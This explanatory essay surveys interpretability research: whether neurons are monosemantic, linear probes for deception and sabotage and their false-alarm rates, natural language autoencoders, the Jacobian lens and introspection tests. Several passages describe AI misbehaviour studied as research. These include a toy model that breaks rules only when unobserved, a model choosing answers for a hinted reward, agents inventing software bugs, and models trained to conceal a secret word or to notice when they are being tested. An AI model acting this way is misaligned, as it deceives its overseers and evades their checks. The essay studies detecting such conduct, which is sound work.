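One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* presented this neuron as the kind of mixture of unrelated things that superposition would produce.

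Cammarata looked at the same pictures again for a single feature they might share, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle have one. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

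The extra cases matter because people can nearly always find something two things have in common. Cats and cars both have two round, shiny spots at the front, so "two round spots" would fit the original pictures as well as "V shape" does. But "V shape" correctly predicts a response to the pool table and none to the dobermann, while "two round spots" predicts the opposite.

The new description may still be incomplete. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat than to an equally sharp V on a blank background, "V shape" describes only part of what it detects. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs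 and other objects share. People who describe neurons only with nouns will tend to see these neurons as mixtures.

*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be stored across several dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Such storage is useless unless something reads it, so this famous example is no longer evidence for superposition in a real network. He knows of no other published circuit with the required structure, but his correction does not show that superposition never happens.

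### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as recursive generalization, in which a neuron that does one thing well acquires related functions during training. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

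Under recursive generalization, someone looking for a hidden mechanism can use a neuron's known meanings as clues to its others. Under superposition, the known meanings give almost no clues, because the network could have grouped its concepts in many other ways that worked nearly as well. However, a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two meanings, so the claim that a neuron's meanings are related is informative only if it rules out some combinations.

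A neuron in a frontier model was nearly such a counterexample. It was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata found that both the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali contained "pr" words. He concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer's understanding more than the neuron itself. He still lists superposition as a possible cause, along with bad tools, bad explanations and poor learning.

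His evidence from retraining is better controlled. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the result look worse. When he retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had a neuron for each kind.

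This shows that design faults can tangle a layer and ordinary improvements can untangle it, at least in an image classifier. Language models may behave differently. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs keep only their strongest activations, which also makes its neurons highly monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one thing. But the same paper explains how compression produces polysemanticity in language models, and its account is closer to superposition than to Cammarata's broader concepts.

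### From 1.7 per cent to 90

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

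A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The simple neuron described earlier replaced negative totals with zero, so it had only one. Neurons in most current language models take two readings of the residual stream and multiply them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the stream, g and u are two sets of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. Readings of 3 and 2 give an activation of about 5.7, while readings of 3 and −2 give about −5.7. The neuron can therefore have different roles when it is strongly positive and strongly negative, and an audit that counts poles would record this as two clean results. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would be clean on both sides, and many of those would still have two different roles.

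Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project.

| | 2023 project | 2026 re-examination | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | Interpretable by the most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job |
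| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Sampling 500 neurons introduces an error of only about 4 points either way. With the model held fixed, the share rose by about 68 points, and the figure for Qwen3-32B is only 20 points higher. Most of the increase comes from different tools and standards, and little from newer models being cleaner. These numbers don't show how much is due to better tools and how much to a more lenient standard. Researchers could help settle this by scoring the new explanations as the 2023 project did, which had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activity from it.

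The standard matters a lot because most neurons have many weak activations. One neuron in the audit responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, or to steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether these neurons have a single function depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts and how broadly they define a function. Tools can also make a neuron seem to have more functions than it does. One tool reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron often activated just before the word "boat".

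Cammarata makes these points himself. He thinks a single score for cleanliness is not very important and kept one only because early readers felt lost without it. In the small samples he examined most closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. This does not mean that each of them has only one function, since a neuron with three related functions would also qualify.

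### What the companion study tested

The technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November and tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model from Alibaba. The five researchers, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire. They focused more on what a neuron does than on whether the texts that activate it look alike. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect on the model.

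The first test was an ablation on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability.

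The result shows that, on average, a model's predictions depend mostly on its strongest activations. It does not show what those activations mean, or that 92 per cent of the neurons are dispensable, since a different set is strong on each token. An average can also hide severe damage on a few tokens. The average loss would rise by the same 2.9 per cent if the loss nearly quadrupled on one typical token in a hundred and stayed the same on the rest. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which implies that removing these did more harm than the average loss suggests. They presumably arise when both of a neuron's readings are negative. Readings of −3 and −2, for instance, give an activation of only about 0.3.

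Keeping 320 neurons in every layer still leaves thousands per token, whereas Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 features. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the transcoder had sizeable errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison and finds that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of units as SAE features do. Arora, Wu and colleagues worked outside Goodfire and published their results months before Cammarata's essay, so their finding independently supports studying neurons directly. It also does not rely on anyone's judgement of what counts as one concept.

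Tigges and colleagues next tested neuron descriptions that AI agents had written after running experiments. Another model used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Its accuracy was 95 per cent "vs random text", which is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American states" would be wrong, but it would still separate a passage about Denver from one about cooking or tax law. The label "sums ending in 5", which Anthropic's researchers had wrongly given to a feature, would probably have passed too, because it still separates 6 + 9 from ordinary prose. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah and Wyoming.

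A score of 95 per cent would also be less useful in practice than it sounds. Suppose that a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, and that the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also flag 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it flagged would be correct.

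The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, had a model predict the neuron's strong activations token by token from its description, and substituted the predictions for the real values. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, which can be less than the total damage. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would lower it by 0.008, repairing 73 per cent of that 0.008 lowers the loss by about 0.0058, or 58 per cent of the total damage.

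To pass this test, a description has to predict where and how strongly a neuron responds, precisely enough to help the model. A label like "American states" would do badly for the Colorado neuron. But the test replaces only one neuron at a time, so it does not show how well the model would work if simulations replaced thousands at once, when their errors could build up from layer to layer.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that allows this has captured something that drives the neuron, but it may omit other triggers. For example, one neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Text about Colorado could activate it to a record level even if the description left out tornadoes.

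Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent, have a small number of functions, which a short description can cover. Such descriptions are good for explaining ordinary behaviour, but they are a poor basis for guaranteeing that a behaviour is absent, because the trigger might lie in a rare mode or in the weak activations that the descriptions cover least well.

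### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Even if every neuron represented a single feature, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream that holds 1,600 numbers per token, or one for every 192 neurons. Most of what they write must therefore overlap with something else.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects models to pack extra features into almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. She argues that if superposition were everywhere, interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She adds that a Goodfire method for breaking up a model's weights finds fewer working parts in MLPs than there are neurons. She presents all this as her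 current view rather than as proof.

On this view, Cammarata's claim about neurons and the superposition hypothesis about the residual stream could both be right. Reading neurons would then be an alternative to SAEs for explaining what an MLP computes. Researchers would still need methods for reading directions to find out what information the stream carries at a given point, including what attention has brought in from earlier tokens.

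### Neurons in combination

The most important objection for safety is that neurons may play a different role in combination, even if each has one clear meaning on its own. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Hindustan Times that explaining some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

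Neurons that seem harmless individually could combine to produce misbehaviour. Suppose that one neuron has an activation of 1 when a rule forbids an action, and another has an activation of 1 when nobody is watching. Both are easy to describe, and a model needs such concepts to follow rules and understand stories. Suppose the first contributes −2 to the model's tendency to take the action and the second contributes 3. When the rule applies, the total is −2 if somebody is watching, so the model obeys, but 1 if nobody is, so it breaks the rule. A description of either neuron would not mention this, because the misbehaviour comes from how the model combines them. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. Most pairs surely don't matter, but descriptions of single neurons don't show which ones do.

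Nanda also thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Other reactions appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models, wrote that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the weight-sparse models, was among the specialists who found the essay merely "fine", according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Even Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful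 early commentary, warned that Cammarata might be right about his finding but wrong about what it means.

Potts made his remark before the companion study appeared. "Hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim that neurons can be described, at least in one model, but it still fits the larger claim that describing them will lead to an understanding of the whole model. Cammarata partly agrees. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. In the essay, he describes the idea that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs as "highly speculative".

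His argument for optimism is that understanding compounds. As in a crossword, each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing. He says larger models help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of smaller parts that nobody would know to look for in advance. But a wrong explanation, like a wrong crossword answer, makes its neighbours harder to solve. The argument therefore needs descriptions that are precise as well as plausible, and accuracy against random text is weak evidence of precision.

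Later measurements suggest that size both helps and hurts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post from late November by inneratom-ai (2026), extends the ablation test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. inneratom-ai points out that Goodfire's figures come from a single model, in which the researchers left one always-on expert untouched. The post measures the share of neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Both figures are well above the 7.8 per cent in Goodfire's test, so Goodfire's model may be unusually sparse, or its design may make the test easier.

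The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest does, but it has about 35 times as many neurons, so it still needs about twenty times as many per token. If neurons become narrower as models grow, each one may be easier to describe, but an explanation of any one answer could involve many more of them. The post has had no formal review, but the models are open, so others can repeat the measurements.

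Researchers have made some progress on combinations of neurons in particular tasks. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. In the task behind Anthropic's Dallas example, they found small sets of neurons that carry out separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state. Steering those sets changed the answer, as swapping features had done in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that work together, instead of starting from a chosen task. In the two tasks that Arora and colleagues studied, researchers knew the right answer and could guess the intermediate steps before they looked, but they would have neither advantage when searching for deception.

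## Detecting and describing internal states

A developer who wants to know whether a model is lying may need only a reliable measurement of its internal state, not an explanation of its neurons or circuits. A probe can provide such a measurement for a property that researchers choose in advance. In 2026, Anthropic published two newer methods that don't require researchers to choose a property first. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in text, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output.

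### How a probe learns

The most common probe is linear. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, uses this form as its baseline:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is an offset. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any score s into a probability. Suppose w is the toy model's refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8), and b is −4. The two declined requests then score 1.0 and 0.6, and the answered one scores −1.2, so the probe's estimated probabilities of refusal are 73, 65 and 23 per cent.

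To find w and b, researchers need labelled transcripts. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, sets y to +1 for training transcripts that contain a falsehood and to −1 for the rest. It then minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−ys))

where s is the probe's score. A score of 3 costs only 0.05 if the transcript does contain a falsehood, but 3.05 if it doesn't. Training changes the probe and leaves the language model as it was. The study fits probes at six layers, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model, which avoids having to guess where the signal is clearest.

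A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of training examples, which may not be what the researchers intended. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. One design in *Beyond Liars' Bench* probes the model after it has answered. It adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the model's reply, and trains the probe on the activations at the end of this text.

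### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a perfectly accurate probe may read information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Suppose the first number in a toy stream determines whether the model refuses, and the second records whether the request contains a swear word. If most refused requests in the training data contain swear words, a probe can predict refusals from the second number alone, even though the refusals don't depend on it.

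Steering along the probe's direction v, by some multiple α, can expose the mistake:

h ← h + αv

In the toy example, changing the first number would affect refusals, but changing the second would not, however large α was. A real experiment also needs a control, usually a random direction of the same length, because any large enough change will disrupt a model. Researchers also have to check that the output still makes sense, because a model that produces only gibberish would stop refusing as well.

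Neither result is conclusive alone. A strong push along a direction may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so success shows that the direction can change the behaviour but not whether it did so in a particular conversation. Failure may mean that the model keeps the same information elsewhere. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) searched for deception directions by repeatedly projecting out the ones they had already found. They found 20 in a model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100 in each of two larger models, where removing a single direction may change very little.

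### How good a detector has to be

Suppose that one case in 10,000 is bad, and that a probe catches 95 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million cases, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would therefore point to a real problem.

To reduce the ratio to one to one, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.0095 per cent. By the 3/n rule, they would need to test about 32,000 harmless cases with no false alarms to show that they had done so.

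An easier way to reduce false alarms is to check the flagged cases again. A linear probe takes only one multiplication per number in the stream, so a developer can run it on everything and send the cases it flags to a slower monitor. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a strange but harmless request may well confuse both.

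Published accuracies look less impressive when deception is rare. Boxo and colleagues tested whether linear probes could tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on those above 7 billion, and exceeded 90 per cent on versions trained to reason. Deception was easier to detect in the larger models, which is encouraging, though the range of sizes was narrow. But if only one argument in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe with 90 per cent accuracy on both deceptive and honest arguments would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each deceptive argument it caught.

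Accuracy also depends on how closely new cases resemble the training data. Google DeepMind's probes for harmful requests worked well on unfamiliar sources, but probes that Son and colleagues trained on refusals due to lack of knowledge did little better than guessing on safety refusals. *Telling FIBS* concludes that probes are effective against sabotage and can catch deception that a model doesn't put into words.

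Researchers have also begun work on deploying probes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on building production-ready probes for Gemini, Google's commercial model. It also cites a 2025 paper that calls probes for malicious inputs a "false sense of security" because they fail to generalise. To judge a deployed probe, an outsider would need its false-alarm rate on real traffic and an estimate of how rare the bad cases are, neither of which can be learned from accuracy on a test set that is half deceptive.

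### Turning an activation into text and back

A probe answers only the question that its makers trained it on. During an investigation, researchers often don't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces readable text without a list of questions or labels. Anthropic has used it in checks before releasing models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study, and each training step goes like this:

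1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation h at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives h in the place where a word's list of numbers would normally go, and writes a description z.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h and produces its own estimate, ĥ.
4. The program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small distance.

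The verbalizer must be trained with reinforcement learning because it outputs words, and the program cannot compute a gradient through a choice of words as it can through ordinary arithmetic.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's estimates give an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

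### Why a good reconstruction need not be a true description

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could learn a code in which "Tuesday" stands for deception and "Wednesday" for honesty, and still reconstruct those activations perfectly. In early experiments, some NLAs began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which already brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. They then penalise the verbalizer for moving far from the summaries' style. These measures keep the text in fluent English, but it can still be false.

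The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a wrong description can still allow a successful reconstruction. The reconstruction proves only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can direct someone to the right guest even if he is drinking soda water.

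There is some evidence that a method can describe internal states well without being the best at detecting them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions were good enough to retrieve the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

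To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. This rules out the "Tuesday" code, but the descriptions could still contain false statements in plain English.

The researchers also tested whether a description captured something that affects the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the NLA's description at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though the lines were sometimes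 odd.

In a second case, the model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. This result is harder to explain away because the edit never told the model to choose an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the edit changed what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but reply that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output, since steering would affect all of these in the same way.

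The same disagreement arises over evaluation awareness. NLA descriptions mention being tested more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often when someone rewrites the test to look realistic. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness also shifts the descriptions as expected. Some internal state clearly tracks the difference, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it might represent that the prompt sounds artificial, rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

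### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't cite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors were common and that further training did not make them less frequent. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by another method.

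These error rates come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Safety investigators want claims about what the model was thinking, and there is no text to check those against. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation never contained.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce made-up content by using two models. One reconstructs the source text from the activation, and the other answers questions about the reconstruction. This method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and by up to 9.3 at recovering details. But an investigator usually has the source text already.

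Some of the most informative tests so far are in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026), which used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method. Bazzani and Mossing first asked the model to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations therefore held information that the model could not readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the document alone, so the advantage may disappear when a strong model can read the text.

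The researchers next tested whether the NLA's descriptions could reveal why the model had made a mistake. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description alone whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, no description of an activation will reliably show which part of a prompt led to an answer.

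They also found that longer training could make NLAs less useful. Descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the techniques behind mathematical answers, even as reconstruction kept improving. We would expect this if the objective rewards identification and makes descriptions true only as a by-product.

Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which another model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could show to be false. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. When the same rewards and penalties were applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judging model could check only claims about the text, so this method doesn't directly correct invented thoughts.

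NLAs are also impractical for covering more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript, because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging helped reveal fabricated facts, which left traces throughout a passage, but hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one point.

NLAs can also describe what further training has changed in a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. NLA descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of these models.

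### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which identifies the words a model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. The J-lens doesn't produce sentences, but it is tied more closely to the model's computations than methods that describe activations in sentences.

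For each layer ℓ, they compute the slope of the final layer's stream with respect to the stream at that layer, and average it over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for every token t and every t′ from t onwards

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) estimates the activation's typical effect on the final stream. The model's last step then turns that estimate into a ranked list of words.

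Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effects of one context. If a nudge in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in each of ten contexts, its average effect is 0.4. A nudge that raises the score by 1 in one context and does nothing in the other nine has an average effect of only 0.1. An older method, the logit lens, skips J(ℓ) and applies the model's last step directly to earlier layers, where the numbers may not yet mean what they do in the final layer.

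In every layer, each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. Each layer has more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the activation's variance.

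### What happened when researchers changed the J-space

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the stream, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

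Swapping the intermediate steps took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used its representation of "spider" before it computed the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also represented the intermediate steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same step. They split each average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, though it held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

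Another experiment, on a real model, shows that a representation can be present without being used for a given task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens regardless of the task that followed. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe for "Spanish" might well have given the same result in both tasks, even though the J-lens vector affected only the first.

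Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of the intervention. With the vectors removed, it did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning.

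The researchers then tried to change the J-space through training. They taught Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, and tested it on tasks without interruptions. In cases where an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

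The result is good evidence that the vectors matter, but it also complicates Amodei's plan to keep internal checks separate from training. After such training, "honest" may appear in the lens because the developers put it there, which makes it weaker evidence of good intentions.

### What the workspace comparison claims

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many specialised processes at once. According to the theory, people can report this part and reason with it, while most processing goes on outside it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, because the model can report the contents of this space, change them on request, reason with them and pass them to many different operations, while routine processing largely bypasses them.

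They do not claim that a language model has the brain's architecture. A standard transformer has no loops within one pass through its layers, and they found no clearly separate specialist processors. They also take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

Gurnee and colleagues also caution that monitoring the J-space isn't sufficient to detect misalignment. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. A harmful habit that had become automatic might also bypass the J-space, as continuing the Spanish passage did.

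Anthropic asked Nanda for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he says his team replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, and he finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, so he would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting part.

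The lens takes much less compute than an NLA because it needs one matrix per layer and no second model. Nanda reports that it works well with as few as ten short prompts. An investigator could scan a whole transcript with the lens and use NLAs only on the suspicious passages.

### Asking the model what it detects

If a model can report some of its internal states, researchers might be able to learn about them by asking it. To check the model's answers, they need to know the right answer in advance, so they create the state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought", then steered it with the direction for a concept in some trials and did not steer it in others.

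Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept correctly. In one trial, it identified an injected direction for text in capital letters. Other models succeeded less often. Opus 4.1 reported the injection before its text showed signs of the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own writing, for example by noticing that it kept writing about the sea.

Grading also needs care. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives graders rules that distinguish noticing a thought about the right word from noticing a thought about something else. The rules also separate out replies such as "I detect a [word]", which suggest that the model has sensed an object.

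Gurnee and colleagues found a reason for some false reports. When they made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", even though they had not injected a thought. "Elephant" was already prominent in the J-space while the model processed the question. When they injected a different J-lens vector at that point, such as the one for "lightning", the model named the new concept in most trials.

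The researchers measured success rates in a simpler version of the task. The model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and they replaced it with another before the model named its choice. They counted a replacement as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two items | 88% |
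| The part of each concept's activation pattern inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |
| The part outside, with re-entry to the J-space blocked | 0% |

The part inside the J-space held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's pattern, and the researchers gave all the changes the same overall size. So the model could report a small part of what it represented and had almost no access to the rest. In an informal forum comment, Viswanath, who has used Anthropic's NLAs on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, similarly writes that the model denied noticing concepts injected outside the J-space, even though they had a causal effect. A model may therefore be wrong even when it honestly reports that it detects nothing.

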